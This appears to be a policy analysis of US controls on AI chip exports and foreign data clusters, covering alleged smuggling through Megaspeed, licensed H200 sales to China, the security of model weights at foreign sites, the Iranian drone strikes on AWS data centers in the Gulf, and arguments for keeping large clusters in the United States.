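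Chinese companies may also have bought many chips openly for their own data centers abroad. BIS had required a license for such sales since 2023, but after it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, sellers could argue that the requirement had lapsed. The news story *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the May 2026 guidance as an attempt to close this gap. One anonymous industry source in the story guessed that hundreds of thousands of chips were exported in the meantime. If that guess is even roughly right, the government's ambiguity did as much damage in a year as smuggling did.

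### Megaspeed

The most prominent suspected case involves Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore. US authorities are investigating whether it helped move Nvidia chips to China. They had announced no charges by mid-November 2026, and the company denies breaking any rules.

Megaspeed began as part of 7Road. Thairath Online describes 7Road as a major Chinese gaming company, while Senator Tom Cotton (2025), in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, called it a government-owned cloud company. 7Road sold the Singapore business to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023, her company sold the business to a shell company whose owner, the Singaporean Tan Yong Pong, later became Megaspeed's chief executive. That same month, BIS began requiring licenses for sales to companies anywhere in the world that had Chinese parents. The timing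 is consistent with either an attempt to avoid that requirement or an ordinary sale. C4ADS says only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show that Megaspeed went on to import about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. More than half were from the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites. The suspicion of smuggling rests largely on the gap of about 50,000 chips.

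Missing chips are not necessarily in China. Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but it didn't say how many chips it had found. Bloomberg also found that two of the eight data center operators Nvidia claimed to have visited said they had no Megaspeed hardware (Stanciuc 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 chips reached China.

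The Commerce and Justice departments gave the official account in a joint statement, which The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) summarizes. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) adds that local law enforcement officers took part in the inspection. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

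The "no sell" list doesn't seem to have stopped the imports. Stanciuc reports that Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, in November 2025. Together they come to about 1.05 billion TPP, more than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to most countries. The chips may have come from a server maker rather than from Nvidia, or from earlier orders. But Nvidia's account has also changed. In November 2025 it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to stop supplying Megaspeed and was told it did not.

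In its defense, Megaspeed said in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had reviewed its sites over six months and found "no evidence" of illegal transfers (quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia has called the diversion claims "debunked". Singapore has confirmed a domestic investigation into Megaspeed over corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers, but its home affairs ministry said it had not investigated Alice Huang over ties to China.

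Chinese companies have obtained advanced AI chips despite US export controls. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority," a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies have also rented computing power from data centers abroad. Limiting large clusters outside the United States could reduce the computing power available to rent there, but it would not by itself stop smuggling or prevent companies from renting chips inside the United States.

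More than a year after several organizations went to look, the number of chips is still in dispute. People who argue for limiting large clusters tend to assume that a government can at least count the chips in them, but in this case even Nvidia, which made the chips, apparently could not. And even if every chip turns out to be in Malaysia or Indonesia, Megaspeed could have rented them all to Chinese customers without an American license until November 2026.

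### One site of 10,000 chips or ten of 1,000

A limit on large clusters makes sense only if cluster size matters. Suppose one company has 10,000 H100s at a single site, while elsewhere ten unrelated companies have 1,000 each.

Smuggled chips are equally useful to China whether they come from one large cluster or several small ones, because a buyer in Shenzhen can take 1,000 chips from each of ten sources and connect them into one cluster of 10,000. Large and small clusters differ in how hard the chips are to steal and how likely someone is to notice.

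A theft is easier to hide at the single site. If the company removes 1,000 chips, it still has a working data center with real customers, and its electricity bill falls by only about 10 percent. A small site that lost 1,000 chips would have none left. The ten small companies could each remove 100 instead, but then ten owners would have to take part, and any of them might reveal the scheme.

One large site is easier to inspect than ten small ones. CNAS counted only six American export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and a smuggler can set up a new shell company in days for a few thousand dollars. Large orders also attract attention before any chips arrive. According to Epoch AI, one order of 2,400 chips for $120 million was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia's staff. An order of 1,000 chips at the same price per chip would have cost $50 million and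 might not have been inspected.

The known cases mostly involve large buyers. In Epoch's list of alleged diversions, Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of 282,000 H100-equivalents, or 89 percent, the opposite of what CNAS expected for 2024. This concentration seems to be a strong argument for watching big buyers, although the list must overstate it somewhat, because investigators and journalists are more likely to discover a billion-dollar scheme than a small smuggling operation. The Megaspeed figure is also the least certain in the list.

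In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the company that bought the servers had no capacity to store or use so many. A limit on the size of data centers would not have applied, because the case doesn't really concern a cluster. A license that required the buyer to show a working site before delivery might have stopped the smuggling. In smuggling cases, the size of the order and the honesty of the buyer matter more than the size of the cluster.

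Site size matters for renting because a tenant can't move the chips. On the earlier assumptions, a training run of 10^25 operations would take about a month at the big site and about ten months at any one of the small ones. A Chinese developer that wants to train a large model would much rather rent the big site.

The ten small sites work about as well as the big one for serving users or fine-tuning several smaller models, and the tenant can spread its business among landlords who don't know of each other. A threshold high enough to cover only the big site would not cover any of these rentals. The 12 million TPP threshold of November 2026 is low enough that each small site would need a license to rent out all its chips to Chinese customers.

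Even a well-designed limit on foreign clusters would leave other routes open. The defendants in the El Monte case allegedly shipped chips from California, and the Chinese universities in the C4ADS study bought theirs as part of larger contracts through uncredentialed suppliers. Some smugglers would switch to such routes if buying through Malaysia became harder, probably at higher prices and in smaller lots. In 2024, CNAS found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks, so there was plenty of room to make smuggling slower and more expensive. Limits could plausibly reduce the flow of smuggled chips a good deal, which is a weaker claim than the fourth premise.

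### Washington's own sales to China

It is odd for the United States to sell chips to China if they are so dangerous in Chinese hands. CyberScoop noted that on the day President Trump announced he would allow sales of the H200, federal prosecutors were arguing that China's access to these same chips would undermine national security. The contradiction came up in a Houston smuggling case, where the judge ordered the Justice Department to produce White House communications about the policy and then reversed himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

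The rule BIS published in January 2026 put conditions on the sales. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). A month later ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). Nvidia went on to sell China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in a single quarter.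 It then stopped shipping them and left Chinese data center revenue out of its forecast (Betz, November 18, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, about an eighth of Epoch's median estimate for smuggled computing power.

The policy substantially weakens the strongest form of the first premise, because a government that believed 10,000 H200s gave China a serious military advantage would not license their sale to ByteDance. It weakens the narrower version less. An H200 has about a quarter of the TPP of a GB300, so someone who wants to preserve an American lead can consistently sell modest quantities of the old chip while withholding the new one. But the quantities might not have stayed modest. The think tank IFP estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have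 21 to 49 times as much newly produced AI computing power as China in 2026. It expects large Hopper sales to reduce that lead significantly, and to add to Chinese production rather than replace it.

The treatment of Chinese companies abroad is harder to defend. BIS kept the presumption of denial for their sites outside China, so ByteDance had a better chance of getting an H200 for Shanghai than for Johor. The risk that a data center in Malaysia will pass chips on is a weak reason for this rule, because at worst the chips would end up in China, where BIS was more willing to allow them. Licensing may not have followed the rule in practice. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that ByteDance and Tencent each had an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips and that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. If so, the licensed sales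 would have put large numbers of Chinese-owned chips into clusters in third countries.

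## The argument that clusters abroad can be robbed, seized or attacked

A foreign cluster can be a security problem even if an American company owns every chip and no customer has links to China. A spy could copy a model running there, the host government could take over the site, or an enemy could bomb it. People who make this argument assume that American developers will train or run valuable models abroad, that outsiders can reach those sites more easily than ones in the United States, and that the loss would be grave.

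The first assumption already holds for running models, but for training them it is mostly a forecast. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that companies run models near their users because distance slows the answers. Training depends much less on location, and the three largest clusters of late 2026 are all in the United States. That could change. When the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, officials boasted that OpenAI planned to take a fifth of it, or 1 gigawatt, which is about what the computers at the largest American site use. But OpenAI still had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal story *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

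### What a thief could take

The model's weights are probably the most valuable thing in the building. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, concentrates on them because they are the product of everything the developer spent on computing, data and research. A thief who has the weights needs only some chips and the model's basic design, which the weights may reveal, to use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

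Weights are also easy to carry. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fit on a pocket-sized drive. An insider with administrator rights could send them over a 100-gigabit network connection in 160 seconds. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, the same theft would take 23 days, long enough for someone to notice. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over such limits, which some thought very useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

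A person with physical access to the machines could also remove a drive, attach a listening device, or replace a part with an altered one. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, worry particularly about colocation, in which several companies rent space in one building. An American developer's servers can stand inches from those of a Chinese tenant, and short-term local contractors do repairs. Colocation sites hold roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity. The risk is plausible, but Shah and Feldman describe no case in which a neighboring tenant stole a model.

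### What encryption and guards can prevent

Encryption protects the weights on a stolen drive, because the files are useless without the key. It offers less protection while a model is running, because a chip can't run a large model on encrypted weights at any practical speed and has to decrypt them first. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the processor, which receives the key after proving that it is running approved software.

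RAND's experts agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was an important next step but wasn't ready for production. It has improved since, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for part of the protection, and that manufacturers don't design commercial chips to withstand physical attack. That omission is serious for a site abroad, where the attacker may control the building.

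RAND grades security by the attacker it should stop:

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centers, encrypted storage and transfer |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Restricted access to weights, a program against insider threats |
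| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". RAND's experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. A few thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

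The levels are probably too optimistic for some foreign sites, because RAND mostly assumed that the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. RAND warned that protecting weights is significantly harder for organizations based in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. A host government doesn't need to work in secret, since it can send its own police to the site.

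Thiergart and colleagues have drafted requirements for reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The machines that hold the weights would sit in an inner enclave at a single facility, with a physical limit on the data that can leave. Staff would go through graded vetting, and nobody would enter the most sensitive areas alone. The draft leaves open whether companies can vet people well enough without government help, which would presumably be weaker for a technician hired in Abu Dhabi than for one hired in Ohio.

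A more basic difficulty is that the draft covers only training and a developer's internal use, on a network with no outside connections. A site that answers customers over the internet needs outside connections, and RAND said that serving a model to customers at SL5 would need new hardware. Nobody yet knows how to protect such sites against a determined state, and they are the clusters that American companies have the best commercial reason to build abroad.

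The harm from a theft would depend on the model. A model that is already on sale and will soon be replaced by better ones gives the thief a temporary advantage. Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with models that can do AI research, which could help a thief build their successors. A developer has little reason to put such a model in a foreign inference site. The methods used to build it are a separate secret, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. That risk is greatest where the researchers work, and they usually don't work in Gulf data centers.

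### If a host seized 100,000 chips

Suppose a host government takes over a site with 100,000 H100s. At the prices in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, the chips cost about $2.5 billion. If they train at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, then in a week they can do

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 604,800 ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

CSIS estimates that GPT-4 and its contemporaries took about 10^25 operations to train, so in theory the host could train two such models within a week. It would probably spend that week trying to gain access to the cluster, because the American operator can cancel passwords and destroy encryption keys remotely, and the engineers who understand the network may refuse to help or leave the country. The host would also need prepared data and tested code for a training run.

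A host that had planned the takeover with local staff would do better. The most valuable thing it could take might be a finished model still running in the chips' memory. To steal it, the host would have to get past whatever protection the chips had and keep the power on, because a military raid that cut the electricity would erase the memory.

In a year, the site could do about 1.2 × 10^27 operations, twelve times the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights. If it had no spare parts and 10 percent of its chips failed at a steady rate over the year (an assumed figure), it would lose only 5 percent of that total. But H100s usually come eight to a server, so if failures were random, only 0.9^8, or 43 percent, of the servers would still have all eight chips working at the end of the year. Technicians would have to move good chips out of damaged servers, so skilled people might be scarcer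 than parts. Failed network switches and cooling pumps could be worse, since one of them can stop many chips.

The site could also keep running for a year without software updates, unless the manufacturer had built in a remote lock. Security flaws would accumulate, but the host could disconnect the site from the internet. The host's engineers could also adapt freely available software to newer kinds of models.

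Doing without new chips would hurt the host more. Epoch AI found that the largest single site has been doubling in size every seven months. If that continues, 100,000 H100s would fall from about 7 percent of the largest site in late 2026 to about 2 percent a year later. With GB300s, the training figures would be about 2.5 times as high but would fall at the same rate. The host would have a valuable national computing center and could train models that were advanced a few years ago, but it could not keep up with the leading American developers.

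A government that seized a cluster would also lose its chip supply, because the United States would surely stop sales to it and no other country could soon provide similar numbers. Seizure makes sense mainly for a government that already expects to be cut off, or that thinks the coming year will decide the AI race.

A host government can pressure a data center's owner more easily than it can seize the site. It can delay a permit, threaten the electricity supply or demand data under local law without sending anyone into the building. Brookings warns that host states could gain leverage over American decisions because moving a data center is expensive, and that Washington might take on new commitments to defend the sites. It compares this to the world's dependence on Taiwan for chips, though it thinks AI infrastructure is unlikely to become that concentrated.

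A host country's leverage over a developer depends on how much of the developer's computing power is there. A company with 5 percent of its chips in the country could probably move the work elsewhere at some cost, while one with 40 percent would have to negotiate. The host also has something to lose, especially if it has paid for the buildings and power plants and still wants more chips. Coercion therefore seems to be a real risk mainly for developers that concentrate their computing in one country.

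### Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf

Physical attack has the clearest precedent of the three harms. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran. In Bahrain, a strike near a third AWS data center damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

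AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centers, so that the whole region should not fail at once. The strikes took two of the three zones in the UAE offline. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Banking, payments and delivery apps failed across the region, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026).

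A second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups where they had them. AWS is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

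Iran's motive is less certain than the damage. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guard claimed the strikes and gave Amazon's support for the American military as the reason. Iran's Fars News Agency described the Bahrain site as a deliberate target, but Amazon says that was the one site the drones did not hit directly. The American military runs some work on AWS, including intelligence tasks that use Claude, but Fortune found no evidence either way on whether the strikes affected it. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for putting military work in commercial facilities. If that is right, keeping such work out of foreign commercial sites would make them less attractive targets, provided the enemy believed the work was not there.

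Iran later threatened the Abu Dhabi campus with "total and complete destruction", and the UAE prepared air defenses around it, according to Ynetnews' *Iran targets OpenAI's $30B UAE data center, threatens 'total destruction' in warning*. By September the UAE was revising the plan, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the new design as a network of smaller, hardened sites instead of one ten-square-mile campus.

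Splitting the campus into several sites makes it harder to destroy but also harder to protect from thieves. Each site that runs a secret model needs its own guards, vetted staff and copy of the weights. RAND recommends keeping copies of the weights in as few places as possible. The separate sites would also be less useful than a single campus for training one large model.

Protecting a data center with concrete is affordable by the industry's standards. Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* puts the possible cost of an underground shelter the size of an average data center at $200 million, before power, cooling and servers. That is 8 percent of the cost of the 100,000 H100s in the seizure example. But a sheltered site still needs power and a way to get rid of its heat, and Brookings doubts that hardening would reliably protect either the site or its electricity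 supply from long waves of cheap drones.

The attacks have not ended construction in the Gulf. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran wanted to make investors hesitate and failed. The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that the developer of the Abu Dhabi campus still expected to deliver its first 200 megawatts in the last quarter of 2026, although Iran and the United States had just exchanged new strikes.

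The damage in March was less serious for American security than the destruction of a large AI cluster would be. The damaged sites were ordinary cloud regions, and the known losses fell mainly on local services and on customers without backups. An attack also gives the enemy nothing to use. A developer that keeps copies of its weights elsewhere loses computing power and time. That loss would be grave only if the developer had no spare chips or needed the lost ones urgently.

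### American sites, close allies and public models

Data centers in the United States are also vulnerable. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI. Officials and operators told Gladstone about an attack on a leading American company's AI data center in which intellectual property was stolen. Gladstone also heard of an attempted attack that could have shut down a similar site for months. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that AI data centers depend on some Chinese-made components, a weakness that locating them in the United States does not remove.

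This objection works well against the fear of hacking, since a server's location matters little to a remote attacker. It works less well against spies on the premises, because American authorities can investigate staff and arrest intruders at home but must rely on others to do so abroad. It hardly works against the fear of seizure or physical attack. No foreign government can requisition a building in Virginia, and a Shahed drone launched from Iran cannot reach one, though saboteurs could attack it if they got there.

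Another objection is that clusters in France or Japan would be safer than clusters in the Gulf. This is largely right for theft and seizure, although Brookings notes that even close allies have their own laws on access to data and their own intelligence priorities. But the countries the United States trusts most are not always the safest from physical attack. The AI Diffusion Rule's most favored list included South Korea and Taiwan, which are both within range of a hostile neighbor's missiles, but not Brazil, which is a much less likely target. A government that ranks countries by trust alone would steer clusters toward some of the places where an enemy could most easily destroy them.

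Many clusters hold no secret model, so the theft argument does not apply to them. They run weather forecasts, recommendation systems or models whose developers have published the weights, and RAND sees no value in guarding copies of something anyone can download. A host could still seize the chips, or an enemy could destroy them, but the loss would be some computing power and local services.

The theft argument is strongest for sites that run an American developer's unpublished weights in a country whose security services the developer can't keep out. Size is a poor way to identify these sites, because the 25 H100s needed to store a model with a trillion weights have a combined TPP of only about 400,000, a thirtieth of the November 2026 threshold. Fears of seizure and attack justify attention to size, but only where users could not soon replace a site's computing power and either the host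 is unreliable or an enemy is close.

The operator's nationality is no better a guide to the risk. The November 2026 rule largely exempts clusters run by American companies from its license requirement, but those are the clusters where American developers are most likely to put their best models. Security conditions on operators would address theft more directly than a limit on the number of chips. A company worried about seizure or drone attacks can keep its only copy of anything important elsewhere.

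## The argument for keeping the largest clusters in the United States

Some people in Washington would rather have a cluster in the United States than in a safe allied country, even if an American company ran it, guarded it well, and had no Chinese customers. They think that a country's share of the world's computing power affects how powerful the country is, that building clusters abroad means building fewer at home, and that the United States can keep its share by limiting what others get. The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which shortages of electricity and building permits in the United States have made harder to defend.

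### Anthropic's case and Feith's

The fullest version of the argument is Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the developer of Claude sent to the Commerce Department in support of the AI Diffusion Rule. Anthropic began with industries that it thought the United States had already lost. The American share of world chip production fell from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent. Chinese firms came to control more than 90 percent of the solar panel industry and 80 percent of the capacity to make lithium-ion batteries, two products that American researchers had helped to develop. Anthropic expected data centers to go the same way:

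1. Chips and electrical grid equipment are scarce, so in the near term companies cannot build both in the United States and overseas.
2. Some foreign governments will offer hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and energy to American companies that build on their territory.
3. Without controls, the companies will accept. Within three to five years, the United States could be a "net consumer of compute" that relies on foreign data centers to run its models and perhaps to train them.
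4. With controls, a country that wants large amounts of advanced computing power has to invest in American data centers and comply with American export rules.

Anthropic thought the Diffusion Rule served this purpose by capping foreign computing power and requiring American companies to keep much of their own at home. The timing mattered because developers were planning much larger clusters, as BIS had noted in the rule's preamble. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it rents very large numbers of chips and foreign buyers compete for them. It wanted countries with good data center security to be able to get more chips through agreements with Washington, and did not ask for a ban.

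David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, accepts the claim about computing power but not the conclusion that the largest clusters should stay in the United States. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) said computing power was likely to decide the AI contest with China, ahead of talent, capital, energy and data. But he credited the present advantage to "the United States and our allies" and wanted America to "export confidently to allies and trusted partners". If computing power in allied countries counts as part of the American lead, putting a cluster in Finland does not reduce that lead.

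### President Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

On September 14, 2026, President Trump posted that he was "not happy" with Google's plan for a large data center in Finland and wanted the company to reconsider. ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026) reports that, according to Trump, Google had chosen Finland because American permits seemed too hard to get.

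Trump went much further at a press conference on November 20. "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries," he said, then added that they could, but "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said his administration would not let a project in Finland go ahead. He argued that otherwise "China will take all of them". He had not told his officials about the idea and did not say how the tax would work or which companies would pay it.

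Bragg (2026) points out in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* that only Congress can impose federal taxes. Trump did not say whether he would ask Congress to impose this one, and no bill or order seems to have followed by early December. BIS could probably get a similar result without Congress by ending the exemption from license requirements for companies headquartered in the United States.

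It isn't clear what Trump meant by China taking the data centers. If he meant that Chinese companies would end up using them or getting the chips, he was repeating the argument about rivals. A site that Google owns and runs in Finland is a poor example of that danger. If he meant that China would win the business, a tax on American companies would make that more likely.

The proposal also conflicts with the November 2026 rule that his own Commerce Department had just adopted, which favors American companies that build abroad over foreign ones. A tax on American companies would reverse that preference, because a Malaysian or Emirati company building a similar data center nearby would not pay it. Companies also have reasons to build abroad that a tax would not remove. Bragg's colleague Ina Fried mentions reliability, short delays for local users, and laws that require companies to process data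 in a particular country or region. An American cloud company that could not comply with those laws would lose customers there.

### Each country's share of computing power

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. It based the estimates on customs records of chips and servers entering each country and on data on domestic production.

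An earlier estimate, in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's newsletter that cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gave both countries somewhat more:

| Estimate | What it covers | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUFG, February 2026 | "Frontier AI compute", 2025–26 | 75% | 15% | Less than 5% in the European Union, 5% elsewhere |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | AI computing power by final location, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |

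The estimates in the table use different methods, so they don't establish that the American share has declined. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data on individual clusters, which ran only to July 2025. They warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because the data covered only verified systems. Customs data have a different weakness, since smugglers don't declare their shipments honestly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents. If the October estimate missed every smuggled chip, adding Epoch's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents would raise China's share by about three percentage points.

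The American share also depends on whether "American" refers to where the chips are, who owns them, or who designs them. The argument for keeping clusters at home concerns location, and 72 percent of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Five American cloud companies own 71 percent, and American companies design the chips that provide about 96 percent. The location and ownership figures are close by coincidence, since the five companies have many chips abroad and other owners have many chips in the United States.

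### What a share of computing power is worth

There is decent evidence that computing power helps a country's AI developers. Anthropic cited an Epoch AI analysis in which American developers had increased the computing power of their training runs about fivefold a year since late 2021, and Chinese developers threefold. If both kept that up for three years, American training runs would use 125 times as much computing power and Chinese runs 27 times as much, so the ratio between them would grow by a factor of almost five. DeepSeek's founder has said that Chinese developers might need up to four times the computing power to match an American result, which would make their shortage worse.

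The benefit does not grow in proportion to computing power, though. The United States hosts about seven times as much computing power as China, but American models are not seven times as good by any commonly used measure. Even Anthropic conceded that DeepSeek had made inroads. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the contest as one between whole economic and political systems, in which the United States leads in chips while China has many engineers and cheap models. On that view, a few percentage points of computing share matter less than how widely a country's businesses use AI.

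All of this concerns China. Friendly host countries raise a different issue, because an American company can be the user of a cluster located abroad. Suppose OpenAI takes the full gigawatt once planned for it in Abu Dhabi. At the world average of 0.67 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, that would power about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Adding them to the world's 20 million would reduce the share located in the United States from 72 to 67 percent, even though an American company would be using all the new chips.

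Location matters in a case like this only if something goes wrong between the two countries or the American government needs the chips itself. During a war, Washington can give orders to a data center in Texas but can only make requests about one in Abu Dhabi. That is a good reason to keep enough clusters at home for emergencies, but not to keep the share as high as possible. The United States already has around 14 million H100-equivalents at home, several times what any plausible, publicly described emergency use would require.

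A longer-term version of the argument is economic. If AI systems come to do much of the world's work, computing power will be something like factory capacity, and the country that hosts it will tax it and set the rules for its use. This argument applies to clusters in Finland as much as to clusters in China. The usual reply is that Americans do not become poorer when an ally builds a factory, unless it replaces an American one.

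### Whether clusters abroad replace clusters at home

Exporting a chip reduces computing capacity in the United States only if the chip could have been running there. If chips are the scarcest input, every chip that goes abroad leaves an American site with one fewer. But if American sites are short of electricity or permission to build, some of the exported chips would otherwise have sat in a warehouse.

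Anthropic wrote in April 2025, when developers were complaining loudly about a lack of chips. It quoted industry leaders who spoke of "begging" for them. Chips were still scarce in 2026, but the quantities had grown so much that power had become a serious constraint too. Feith cites an estimate by IFP that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026. The B300 is the GPU in Nvidia's GB300 and uses up to 1,400 watts, so running them all would take

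6.89 million × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 9.6 gigawatts,

before any power for cooling, networking or other processors. If 72 percent of them stayed in the United States, they would need 6.9 gigawatts there. Keeping the rest at home as well would take another 2.7 gigawatts, more than three times the average consumption of San Diego, for a single year's chips.

The United States might be able to supply that much power. As of December 2025 it had about 4,000 data centers operating and almost 3,000 more planned or under construction, according to Bragg. A limit on exports would also give developers a stronger reason to pay for new power plants at home. But Anthropic cited a projection that American AI would already need 50 gigawatts of additional energy capacity by 2030, nearly fifty times what the computers at New Carlisle use. If the industry has trouble reaching that figure, it can't easily take on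 the clusters that would otherwise be built abroad.

Local opposition makes it harder to build data centers in the United States. Bragg cites Ballotpedia, an encyclopedia of American elections, which counted 53 ballot measures on data centers in 13 states through November 2026. Voters favored limiting development in 52 of them. Fifty-three measures are few next to 3,000 projects, and a developer that loses in one town can try another. But the votes were so one-sided that officials elsewhere will surely notice, and the delay from changing sites may cost a developer more than the move itself.

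Congress has started to deal with the shortage directly. Daly and Cooper (2026) report in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that the Senate passed a bill on November 19 to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. The bill, which still needed the House's approval, would also make data centers pay for their energy and for upgrades to the larger transmission network. If it works, it will probably do more to keep clusters in the United States than a tax on foreign ones, because it would remove the reason Trump gave for Google's choice.

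Building abroad isn't easy either. Tom's Hardware's *Finland orders Google to stop work on two AI data centers* reports that Finnish authorities halted construction over alleged deforestation, and that Google admitted falling short of its own standards.

The comparison with solar panels is also weaker than it looks. Solar manufacturers moved partly because they could make the same panel more cheaply elsewhere and ship it back. In a data center, the chips are the main expense, and they cost about the same everywhere. An H100 running at full power all year uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, which costs roughly $490 at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A country that offered electricity at half that price would save the owner about $1,200 over five years on a $25,000 chip. That saving is worth having but unlikely to make an industry relocate. Fast access to power and large subsidies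 could, so Anthropic's point about foreign governments' offers is stronger.

So far, the prediction has not come true. BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two weeks after Anthropic's filing, and for the next eighteen months no cap kept American companies from building abroad. The United States still had about 72 percent of the computing power, and the three largest sites in the world were all American. Anthropic allowed three to five years, so it could still be right. The war with Iran has also slowed the most ambitious foreign project. But if the economic incentives to build abroad were as strong as the filing suggested, more construction there should be visible by now.

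The shortage of grid equipment is the best remaining reason to expect that clusters abroad will displace American ones. Transformers, unlike electricity, can be shipped overseas, so a large transformer bought for Abu Dhabi is one that a utility in Ohio can't have. An export limit on chips would reduce that competition, at least for a while, but only very indirectly.

### Huawei's output and what it could export

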